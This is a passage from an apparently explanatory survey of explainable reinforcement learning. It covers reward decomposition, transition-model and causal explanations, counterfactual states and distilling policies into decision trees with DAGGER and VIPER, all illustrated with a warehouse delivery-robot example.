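Juozapaitis and colleagues tested neural-network versions of the three algorithms in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure that was small enough to calculate the true component values. The drQ and SARSA versions learned the best policy, and their component values came close to the true ones. The HRA version did neither, and from the cell below the treasure, its agent kept walking into a wall instead of stepping up to collect the reward. Its gold value included the reward from a later trip to fetch gold, which stepping up would have ruled out by ending the episode.

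The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. The drQ and SARSA agents consistently landed safely, while HRA's policy kept getting worse. The two experiments show which ways of learning the reward components work, but neither included an agent trained on the undivided reward, so they don't show whether splitting the reward lowers the return.

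Septon and colleagues made that comparison in a driving simulation and found that the two agents' average rewards were in the same range. However, their agents learned the components separately, as in HRA. Such an agent picks the action with the highest total, so the bars still show the numbers that determined its choice, but they may not show the rewards it will later collect, because each component's estimate can be based on different future actions.

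The most thorough comparison is by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces, with three decomposed versions of it in eight simulated environments. The simplest decomposed version had a clearly lower return than ordinary SAC.

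One cause was SAC's safeguard against overestimating Q-values, which trains two networks and uses the lower estimate. Applying this rule to each component separately makes the total too low. Suppose one network estimates the short aisle's time and collision values as −4 and −6, and the other estimates them as −6 and −3. The totals are −10 and −9, but adding the lower value of each component gives −12. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take all the components from the network with the lower total.

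One network also has to learn several values at once, and an adjustment that improves one estimate can make another worse. The researchers added a training technique that reduces such conflicts. With both changes, the decomposed agent's return across the eight environments was slightly higher than SAC's, though it varied more between runs. The return was significantly higher in one environment, where a two-legged robot crosses an obstacle course. In another, with a simulated four-legged robot, the version without the added training technique did worse than all the others.

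These results suggest that decomposition does not have to reduce the return, although a careless implementation can. They come from simulations whose rewards were already sums of separate parts, and the researchers make no strong claim about when decomposition will outperform ordinary SAC.

### Finding faults in an agent

Much of the evidence that reward decomposition is useful comes from developers examining their own agents. In Lunar Lander, designers add shaping rewards, which are small extra rewards for behaviour such as keeping a low speed or a steady angle, to guide learning towards a safe landing. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. This could not be seen from the agent's return, because it landed well.

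They also noticed large positive values for components that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. They traced the error to the program that adjusts the network's parameters. It sometimes produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. A single Q-value would probably have hidden the error, since a positive total is not suspicious.

MacGlashan and colleagues found another fault by comparing each component's predictions with the rewards the agent received. After touchdown, the prediction for the landing reward stayed flat when it should have changed. The simulator gave the reward only many steps later, and the agent's input didn't change in the meantime. The predictions improved once the input included the time since the spacecraft stopped moving.

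They also measure a component's influence, meaning how much the agent's action would change without it. For continuous actions, they find the direction in which a small change of action would most improve the total, then check how much that direction changes when the component is removed. For the robot's choice between two aisles, it is simpler to remove each component in turn. The robot still takes the long aisle when delivery or time is removed, but takes the short one when collision is removed. Delivery therefore has a high value but no influence on this choice.

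MacGlashan and colleagues used influence to help explain why a two-legged robot was slow to start walking. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, so the robot tended to stand still. When they started the penalty at 1% of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robot made more progress early on.

Non-developers can use the bars too. Septon and colleagues found that the bars helped participants identify an agent's priorities. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared them with saliency maps in an experiment with 124 non-experts. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a robot's decomposed values to a language model to use in explanations.

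### Explaining an agent that is already trained

A trained agent with a single Q-value doesn't store separate values for each reward component, and they can't be recovered from the total because many combinations add up to the same number. Instead of retraining the agent with a divided reward, its owner can estimate how much the existing policy earns from each component. This leaves the policy and its return unchanged.

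In one method, described in *CrystalBox* (2023), the developer runs the trained policy many times and records the rewards of each type. A second model then learns to predict the future total of each type from the state and the action.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator instead of a trained predictor. A language model reads the code for the reward, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return each part separately. Another language model checks the result. The simulator then runs the policy forwards from the chosen state and action and records the reward from each part over time.

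This method was tested on an industrial control task with four connected water tanks, where adjusting the level in one tank affects the others. The program matched users' questions to the right explanation tool 96.7% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the language model split the reward correctly, which an engineer would still need to check. The method also requires the reward code and a good simulator, and an outside auditor may have neither.

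These estimates describe the consequences of the agent's policy, but the agent didn't use them to choose. If a badly trained robot entered the occupied short aisle, a post-hoc chart could show a total of 0 for that aisle and 2 for the long one. The chart would be useful evidence of a mistake, but it wouldn't explain why the robot made it.

### Choosing the components

The designer has to choose the components, normally before training, and the choice affects the explanation. Suppose the designer splits the collision penalty equally between injury and damage. The long aisle then has two advantages of 3 each, and neither alone outweighs the time disadvantage of 4. The minimal explanation must include both, even though the robot and its decision are unchanged. If the designer instead combines time and collision into one component called "travel cost", the chart shows a single advantage of 2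 and hides the trade-off.

Some rewards don't divide usefully. If the robot received a single reward for an undamaged parcel that arrived on time, a chart would have only one bar, equal to the Q-value. The method of MacGlashan and colleagues requires the reward to be a weighted sum, though each component can be a complicated function of the state. At the other extreme, Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 with more than ten reward types. The MSX can shorten such a list, but only when a few components dominate the decision.

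An algorithm could find the reward components itself. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) propose such a method in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, noting that earlier methods for splitting the reward either needed prior knowledge of the task or reduced performance. Learned components may help training, but an explanation needs components that people recognise. A component that mixes part of the time penalty with part of the collision penalty would be hard to name.

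### What the bars leave out

The bars are estimates and can be wrong. If the robot never met a person in training, it might predict a collision penalty of 0 for an occupied aisle. Errors in different components can also cancel out. Estimates of −7 for time and −3 for collision in the short aisle would give the correct total of −10, so the robot would behave correctly, but the chart would make the collision risk look half as large as it is. Checking the agent's return would miss this error, which can be found by comparing each prediction with the rewards received. That comparison is only possible for actions the agent takes, so someone would have to try the actions it avoids in a simulator.

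Even an accurate chart doesn't show what caused a difference. A collision advantage of 6 doesn't show whether the robot detected a person or a pallet, but a feature-importance method applied to the collision component could. Nor does it show whether the −6 represents a 30% chance of losing 20 or a certain loss of 6, which an explanation of predicted consequences could. Milani and colleagues suggest combining decomposition with training-data attribution, which would show the experiences behind each component's estimate. They consider further steps like this necessary before people can act on the explanation.

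The values also apply only to the current policy. Before the junction, the robot has an expected time penalty of 6 and an expected collision penalty of 0. If its owner made collisions much less important and retrained it, it would always take the short aisle, with an expected time penalty of 4 and an expected collision penalty of 3. Reweighting the old bars would not give these figures.

### Agents with adjustable priorities

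In multi-objective reinforcement learning, designers keep the rewards separate and do not fix their relative importance. Training produces either a set of policies or one policy that takes the user's preferences as input. The useful policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

A small change in preferences can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose the robot's owner divides a total weight of 1 between time and collisions. With a person in the short aisle, the long aisle is better when 6w > 4(1 − w), where w is the weight on collisions. This simplifies to w > 0.4, so the robot takes the short aisle at w = 0.39 and the long one at w = 0.41. An RDX that includes the weights explains either choice, but someone selecting a policy also needs to know how the agent behaves over whole trips.

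The expected return on each objective may not be enough to answer this question. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, point out that policies with similar returns can behave very differently, and they propose diagnostic tools to find such cases. For example, two robots might take equally long and equally safe detours, one past the loading bay and the other past the offices. Their returns would match on every objective, even though the office staff would notice which route a robot took.

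*TREX* (2026) looks for the patterns of behaviour that serve each objective. The method records episodes from an agent trained with a chosen preference between the objectives, cuts them into segments of 20 steps and groups similar segments into clusters. It then trains a smaller agent to imitate all the recordings, and further imitators that each leave out one cluster. If leaving out a cluster raises the return on one objective and lowers it on another, the behaviour in that cluster probably affects the trade-off.

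The clearest results come from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot rewarded for speed and for saving energy. The table shows the returns when both objectives have equal weight.

| Training data for the imitator | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 (short, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 (long, fast strides) | 2,206 | 2,004 |
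| Without cluster 2 (long, fast strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Clusters 0 and 2 fit the expected pattern, because removing slow hops made the robot faster and removing long strides made it slower and more economical. Cluster 1 doesn't fit, because it also consists of long strides but removing it increased speed. The descriptions come from watching the segments nearest the centre of each cluster, so they may miss other behaviour in the cluster.

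When speed was weighted three times as heavily as energy saving, removing any one cluster changed each return by less than 5%. The method therefore found no influential behaviour at that setting.

Another reason for caution is that the method compares imitators with each other, and even the one trained on all the data can differ from the original agent. In the equal-weight HalfCheetah test, that imitator's speed return was about 10% lower than the original agent's. The published returns are single figures without a range, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The analysis also takes a lot of computation because each cluster requires training another policy, but it leaves the original agent and its return unchanged.

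### Competing objectives in language models

Language models can also learn from several rewards at once. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, 2026) gives helpfulness and honesty as an example of competing objectives. It introduces a measure of how strongly objectives conflict and a method for estimating how feedback on some trajectories affects learning on others. The paper is mainly about efficient training, but a developer could use these estimates to investigate where a trade-off came from.

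*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) studies models that process images and text and receive separate rewards for correct format and accurate answers. It uses "reward decomposition" to mean optimising these rewards separately during training. The paper derives a limit on how much worse this can be than optimising them together. The limit is small when the rewards vary almost independently, when there are few of them, or when training compares many answers to the same question.

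That result is about how well the model learns, and it doesn't explain a particular answer. An RDX would have to compare the answer with a specific alternative, for example by showing that a blunt reply scored 3 points higher for honesty and 2 points lower for helpfulness than a flattering one. Those scores would explain the model's choice only if the model had used them to choose. A language model normally answers without calculating them, so a chart of them would have the same limitation as a post-hoc chart for the robot.

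## What does the agent expect to happen next?

A reward difference explanation shows how much better the long aisle scores on collisions, but not how likely a collision is. A transition model can supply that probability. For the robot at the occupied aisle, it predicts that the short aisle would take 4 steps with a 30% risk of collision, while the long aisle would take 8 steps with no risk.

People can follow this answer without knowing the reward function. Some methods shorten it further, to a chance of success. Milani and colleagues describe work by Cruz and colleagues that uses a memory of past episodes to produce statements such as an 85% chance of completing the task with the chosen action and 38% with another. If success means a delivery without a collision, the robot's figures are 100% for the long aisle and 70% for the short one. Leaving out the long aisle's four extra steps can mislead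 people. If the short aisle's collision risk were 10%, the long aisle would still have the higher chance of success but would have the lower return (2 against 4).

### The world, the model and the agent

A statement about the risk in the short aisle can refer to the actual risk in the warehouse, the prediction of a model trained to estimate it, or the numbers the agent used, and all three can differ.

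| Subject | Robot example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse | 30% of entries into the occupied aisle end in a collision | Repeat the situation many times in an accurate simulator |
| A learned transition model | Predicts 10%, because its data include few such entries | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| A model-free agent | Holds Q-values of 0 and 2 and no collision risk at all | Inspect its computation |

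A model-free agent learns Q-values or action probabilities without learning which states follow from its actions. For such an agent, a true statement about the warehouse explains why the long aisle is a good choice, but not why the agent chose it. The explanation would be the same for a robot that had learned to avoid people and one that had only learned to avoid yellow vests. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainability in reinforcement learning* that a truthful explanation must take into account the decision-maker's own computation. By that standard, predicted consequences are evidence about a model-free agent's action but should not be presented as its reasons for acting.

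Some agents do plan with a model, so their predictions affect their decisions even when the predictions are wrong. If the robot planned with the faulty 10% estimate, it would value the short aisle at 4 and enter it. A faithful explanation of that choice would give the 10% estimate as the reason, although the real risk is 30%.

### Comparing two courses of action

A transition model can also compare the agent's policy with an alternative that the user proposes. The method that van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, propose simulates both:

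1. The user asks why the agent follows its policy and not some other course of action.
2. The program turns the alternative into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions the user named: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). Here Q_t holds the agent's own values and Q_I the bonus.
3. A transition model, either given or learned separately, runs both policies forward from the current state for a fixed number of steps.
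4. Classifiers translate the simulated states and results into terms that people know, such as "next to a person" or "collision".
5. The explanation lists the consequences that differ.

The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the current state, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the agent's normal behaviour. The user can therefore ask about a short deviation without specifying everything the agent should do afterwards.

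The owner might ask why the robot doesn't always take the short aisle. Over 100 trips, the robot's policy takes 600 steps from the junction and causes no collisions. Always taking the short aisle would take 400 steps and cause 15 collisions on average. Unlike any comparison at a single junction, this answer covers the whole policy.

When outcomes are uncertain, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step, or building a chain of states with their probabilities. The first option would fail for the robot because it would pass safely through the occupied aisle 70% of the time. The simulation would therefore show the short route taking 4 steps without a collision, and the robot's detour would look like a mistake. Simulating many random runs avoids this problem, although 100 runs would still leave a typical error of about 5 percentage points in the estimated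 risk.

van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a grid with traps, a monster and a forest. The participants preferred explanations that covered the policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers caution that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple task, which may have made explanations of it seem trivial. The survey also asked only which explanation people found more helpful, without testing what they had understood.

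A contrast shortens an explanation, but the reader has to keep the other policy in mind. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared contrastive explanations of a policy with complete ones in a user study. Complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. The result may apply less to users who chose the alternative policy themselves, but it suggests that a list of differences is not always easier to understand.

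### Expectations learned alongside the Q-values

A simulation shows what a policy would do. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, want to know which future states the agent's Q-values were based on. Their method keeps a second record during training, called a belief map, which counts how often the agent can expect to visit each state and take each action there. Whenever the algorithm updates a Q-value, it updates the matching map in the same way:

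H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(1 + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)).

Here 1 stands for a map with a single count at the current state and action, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. For the robot, three counts are enough. The table starts at zero and uses a learning rate of one half.

| Occupied short aisle | Steps | Collisions | Deliveries | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
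| After a trip with a collision | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −7 |
| After a second trip, without a collision | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| True averages | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each count by its reward (−1, −20 and 10) and adding the results gives the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds after every update when the agent stores its values in a table and both the Q-values and the counts start at zero. The proof does not extend to neural networks, because their random starting values do not satisfy this equation.

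They also argue that nobody can, in general, recover these expectations from the finished Q-values. In their proof, an agent can take either of two routes, and each ends in a reward of 2. The starting state has a value of 2 in both cases, so nobody can tell from that value which route the agent expects to take. The robot's Q-value of 0 is ambiguous in the same way, because an aisle with 4 steps and a 30% collision risk has the same value as one with 10 steps and no risk.

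Despite this proof, an owner who has the policy and an accurate simulator can still run a trained agent and watch where it goes, but can't recover the mistaken expectation behind a value. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of stored games, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21. A simulation with the real odds would show the early stopping but not the overestimate that caused it.

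In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the researchers subtracted the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one. In one state, the difference showed two equally good routes. In another, it showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

The maps quickly become very large. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 state-action pairs. A full table needs a row of 3,000 counts for each starting pair, or 9 million entries in total. Yau and colleagues suggest counting concepts that people recognise, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states. The three counts for the robot are a small example of this.

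### "Why" and "why not" from a causal graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses an action influence graph to answer questions. Each node is a variable that describes the situation, and each arrow is labelled with an action through which one variable affects another. A person draws the arrows. During training, a program uses the agent's stored experience to fit an equation to each arrow, which estimates the size of the effect.

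Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent has four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training soldiers and attacking. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists what the graph's nine variables stand for, including the numbers of workers, depots, barracks, soldiers, and destroyed enemy units and buildings.

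To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that bring rewards. More depots allow more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings. In a long chain, the program reports only the first and last links.

For "Why not build barracks?", the program also traces the chain for barracks, uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which that action would be best, and compares them with the current conditions. In the published example, the agent has one supply depot and the estimated best number is three, so the answer is that the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings. A graph for the delivery robot would link the person and the choice of aisle to collisions. The answer to "Why not the short aisle?" would be that someone is standing there and that entering would raise the collision risk from 0 to 30%.

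Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. With the best of three fitting methods, the predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% to 86% in five other tasks. Accuracy was lowest for a walking robot with continuous actions, which their method can't yet handle well.

### The StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues then tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. One group saw only video of the game. Another also received explanations that named the variable an action was likely to increase. The other two received causal explanations, one in a standard version and one with more detailed actions. After five clips in which they could ask questions, participants watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned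 1.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The standard causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from either. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and people without explanations did little better. The causal group averaged about five and a half correct answers out of eight, and the group without explanations just over four.

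Participants also rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1 point higher than the relevant-variable ones, on a five-point scale, for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. Ratings of how well they felt they understood did not differ significantly. Compared with video alone, the causal explanations scored significantly higher only for sufficient detail.

Trust did not change significantly on any of its four measures: confidence, predictability, reliability and safety. The researchers suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player. If it wasn't trustworthy, the result is not a failure, because a good explanation of a weak agent should not make people trust it more.

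A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that this method's equations describe the environment, so they explain why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it. It therefore takes the reasons from a surrogate model of the policy and adds a prediction of the later action that the current one makes possible. For example, an explanation might be that the agent trains soldiers now so that it can attack later.

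Ninety people each tried no explanation, the earlier causal explanations and the new ones, with a different game scenario for each condition. In every scenario, people made better predictions with the new explanations than with none. The new explanations clearly beat the causal ones only in a cooperative building task, where participants chose the right action 81% of the time, against 50% with causal explanations and 46% with none. The causal explanations beat no explanation in only one scenario, and on only one of two statistical tests. The benefit in the first study may therefore depend on the task.

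### How errors grow over long predictions

A simulation feeds each predicted state back into the model to get the next one, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and a single error spoils the rest of the forecast. The chance that a forecast of n steps is entirely correct is 0.98ⁿ, which is 92% for the 4 steps of the short aisle, 85% for the 8 steps of the long one, 36% for 50 steps and 13% for 100.

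Real errors don't follow this formula exactly. Some cancel out, as when the walls of an aisle keep the robot on course despite a small error in its predicted position. Others get worse, because a wrong prediction can lead to a state that was missing from the model's training data, where the next prediction is even less reliable.

"Why not?" questions are especially prone to this problem because they are about actions a trained agent avoids, which rarely appear in recordings of its normal work. The developer can keep the data from early training, when the robot still explored at random, or collect new data in a simulator. Limiting the forecast to the few steps that matter for the question also helps.

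### When a correlation is not a cause

A model can also predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose again that a low battery always coincides with an occupied aisle at the end of a shift. A model trained on these trips could predict collisions from the battery level, and it would be accurate as long as the pattern held. But if the owner asked what would happen after recharging the robot first, the model would predict a safe trip even though a person was still standing in the aisle.

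The end of the shift is a confounder, a factor that influences both the battery level and the collision rate. Milani and colleagues warn that users may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a causal relationship. One way to test for causation is to change the battery level in a simulator, leave the person in place, and see whether the collision rate changes.

In an action influence graph, a person decides which arrows exist, so the program can't add a false one from battery to collision. But it can't correct the person's mistakes either, and Madumal and colleagues list the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, estimate the graph from recordings of a trained agent. Experts still choose the variables, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. For each pair of variables, a statistical model f then estimates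 how much one affects the change in the other while the remaining variables x stay the same:

effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x),

where 1 and 0 are a higher and a lower value of the supposed cause. The model produces many estimates of this effect, and the program draws an arrow only if the middle 95% of them lie on the same side of zero. One graph summarises all the recorded games, and a second kind shows the strength of each effect in a particular situation.

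Zhang and colleagues tested whether the causes in the graph were enough to predict the agent's actions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Task | CausalXRL | Decision tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 91.4 | 94.1 | 88.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 88.7 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| PongDuel (two players) | 90.2 | 88.3 | 81.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite (strategy game) | 86.0 | 80.3 | 75.3 |

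The test used only situations in which the graph contained a cause for the action. It is also a weak test of causation, since the battery level in the example above would predict the robot's choice of aisle well. Reading the graph as causal assumes that the chosen variables include every confounder. In the strategy game, the variables include unit counts but not positions, so an attack on the base could affect both what the agent builds and what it loses without appearing in the graph.

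Eight experienced strategy-game players also tried the method. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly with the causal graphs, but only four of eight with feature-importance scores and access to earlier moments of the game. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because the group was small. One player read two arrows pointing in opposite directions as a contradiction until the experimenter explained that they showed a trade-off between two types of unit. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates of the policy's behaviour and do not claim to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

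### What would have to be different

Other "what if?" questions change the situation instead of the action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four methods for finding counterfactual states, which are situations where the agent would act differently.

GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network to generate an altered state directly. The other three methods, all versions of RACCER, search for states that the agent could reach, so they need a simulator. RACCER-HTS searches a tree of possible action sequences. RACCER-Advance looks for future changes. In the robot example, it might find that after a short wait, the person leaves and the robot takes the short aisle. RACCER-Rewind changes past actions, and might find that the robot would have reached the junction before the person did if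 it had not stopped to recharge.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the library on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system with five stations. The agent decides how many bikes to move between which stations, using 38 features such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The researchers selected 100 states where the choice of action mattered a lot.

| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
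|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER-HTS | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

All four methods found an answer for 99% of the states. The fast method needed more than half a day of training beforehand, and some of its states were impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it had room for. The search methods avoid such states but are too slow for an operator who needs an answer at once.

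Even RACCER-HTS changed about 12 of the 38 features on average. An operator who wants to know why the agent moved bikes to a certain station would have to work out which of those changes mattered. The evaluation did not include users, so it doesn't show whether operators could do this.

### Effect on performance

Fitting a transition model to an already trained agent doesn't change the agent's return. The methods of van der Waa and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues can work this way.

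Learning the explanation during training takes extra memory or computation. A belief map doesn't alter the Q-values that the agent learns, but it requires a second table or network that can be much larger than the one for the Q-values. The equations of Madumal and colleagues require far fewer resources, and fitting them took between a thousandth of a second and about three seconds in the six tasks.

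An agent that plans with a model uses it to choose actions, so errors in the model do affect the return. The planning robot with the 10% estimate enters the occupied aisle and averages a return of 0, when it could have earned 2 in the long aisle. Replacing an agent's model with a simpler one that people can read could also change its decisions, for better or worse. If no model or simulator exists, the owner has to build one first. The lack of one also rules out some methods from other families, such as the policy summary TLdR.

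## Can the network's policy be copied into a readable decision tree?

With feature importance, reward decomposition and transition models, the agent's network usually still chooses the actions. A decision tree trained to imitate the network can also explain it, but the owner can go further and let the tree choose the actions instead.

A decision tree is a set of tests arranged like a flow chart. Each test compares one feature of the state with a cutoff, and each path ends in a leaf that names an action. The delivery robot needs only one test, which checks whether there is a person in the short aisle. If there is, the robot takes the long aisle, and otherwise it takes the short one. Researchers count both tests and leaves as nodes, so this tree has three.

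A program called CART builds such trees from examples, which here are states paired with the actions the network chose. It tries every feature and cutoff and keeps the test that best separates the actions. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of examples with action k. If half the robot's recorded trips use each aisle, the impurity is 0.5. Splitting the trips by whether a person is present lowers the impurity to 0 in both groups, while splitting them by battery level leaves it at about 0.5, so CART chooses the first test. In a larger problem, it would then split each group again.

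### Why plain copying goes wrong

The simplest way to copy a network is behaviour cloning, which records the actions the network (the teacher) chooses in different states and fits a tree (the learner) to those records.

Suppose the robot also has to steer along the aisle. The teacher stays in the middle, so the recording contains no states close to the shelves. If the tree makes a small mistake and the robot drifts towards a shelf, the recording has no example of how to turn back, so the tree's next action is likely to be wrong too.

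Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let an episode have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π. If the learner π disagrees with the teacher π* in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

At each of the T steps, the learner has about an ε chance of making its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T further steps. In some problems the loss in performance does grow in proportion to εT², so no better general limit exists for plain copying.

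The limit improves if ε is the share of disagreements in the states that the learner itself reaches:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

u is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the teacher can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, which makes the limit quadratic in T again. The table compares the two limits for ε = 0.001 and u = 2.

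| Episode length T | T²ε | uTε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |

In the last row, the first limit is so loose that it allows the learner to pay the full cost at every step.

### DAGGER: labels for the learner's own states

To get a small ε in the second limit, the learner needs training examples from the states it reaches. DAGGER, short for dataset aggregation, is the procedure that Ross and colleagues devised to collect them:

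1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first learner.
2. Run the learner and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of these states with the action that the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new learner to the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the learner that does best in a final test.

When the first tree lets the robot drift towards a shelf, the network labels those states with "steer back to the middle", so the next tree can learn from examples of how to recover. Labelling is tedious for a human teacher, but a trained network can label thousands of states quickly. The teacher can also take some of the actions in step 2, which stops a poor early learner from filling the data with states that a better one would never reach.

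Ross and colleagues tested DAGGER on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the learner copied a human driver's steering. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce its falls from the track, because those laps were all very similar. With DAGGER, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a learner trained only to copy it often got stuck right in front of them. DAGGER's early learners got stuck too, but the teacher labeled those positions with the correct actions, and later learners learned from these labels how to get free.

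None of these learners was a decision tree. The Super Mario learner used four linear formulas, one per button, with 27,152 input features, too many for anyone to read as an explanation. DAGGER is a general imitation procedure, and its result is readable only if the developer chooses a readable kind of learner.

More recent theory is more favorable to plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, even without DAGGER, the reward a copy loses relative to its teacher can grow linearly with episode length. For teachers that always choose the same action in the same state, their result requires training with the logarithmic loss and a type of learner that can represent the teacher's policy exactly. A small tree usually can't represent a large network exactly, so the result provides little support for copying a network into a readable tree.

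In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, to trained networks. DAGGER did better than plain copying on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

### VIPER: more weight on costly mistakes

DAGGER in its basic form treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this leads to much larger trees than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state a weight:

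w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum over all actions a.

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the teacher's policy. The weight is therefore the largest drop in expected return that one wrong action in that state could cause. For the robot, the weight is 2 − 0 = 2 when the short aisle is occupied and 6 − 2 = 4 when it is clear.

VIPER then works as follows:

1. Run the teacher in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round, and record the states.
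2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from the data at random, with each example's chance of selection proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this set with CART.
5. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best one.

If the data contain equal numbers of occupied and clear states, the training set will have about twice as many clear states as occupied ones. The final tree still splits only once, on the person, because that split reproduces both of the teacher's choices.

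The weights matter when a tree is too small to copy the whole policy. Suppose the short aisle is occupied on 60% of trips and the tree isn't allowed any tests, so it has to choose the same aisle every time.

| Tree | Agreement with the teacher | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the long aisle | 60% | 2 |
| Always the short aisle | 40% | 2.4 |

Without weights, CART picks the long aisle because that choice matches the teacher's more often. With weights, the occupied states count for 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the clear states for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so CART picks the short aisle, which has the higher return. The tree with the highest fidelity can therefore differ from the tree with the highest return.

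The teacher's average return here is 3.6, so the two trees lose 1.6 and 1.2. Each loss equals that tree's weighted mistakes. Bastani and colleagues prove in general that the return a learner loses is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the states it visits, where a is the learner's action.

VIPER's weight uses the worst possible action instead of the learner's action, which can hide how much the learner's mistakes matter in different states. Suppose the robot could also drive into a wall, with a Q-value of −50. The weights would become 52 for occupied states and 56 for clear ones, although choosing the wrong aisle would still lower the return by only 2 or 4. The occupied states would count for 31.2 in total and the clear ones for 22.4, so the tree without a test would go back to choosing the long aisle.

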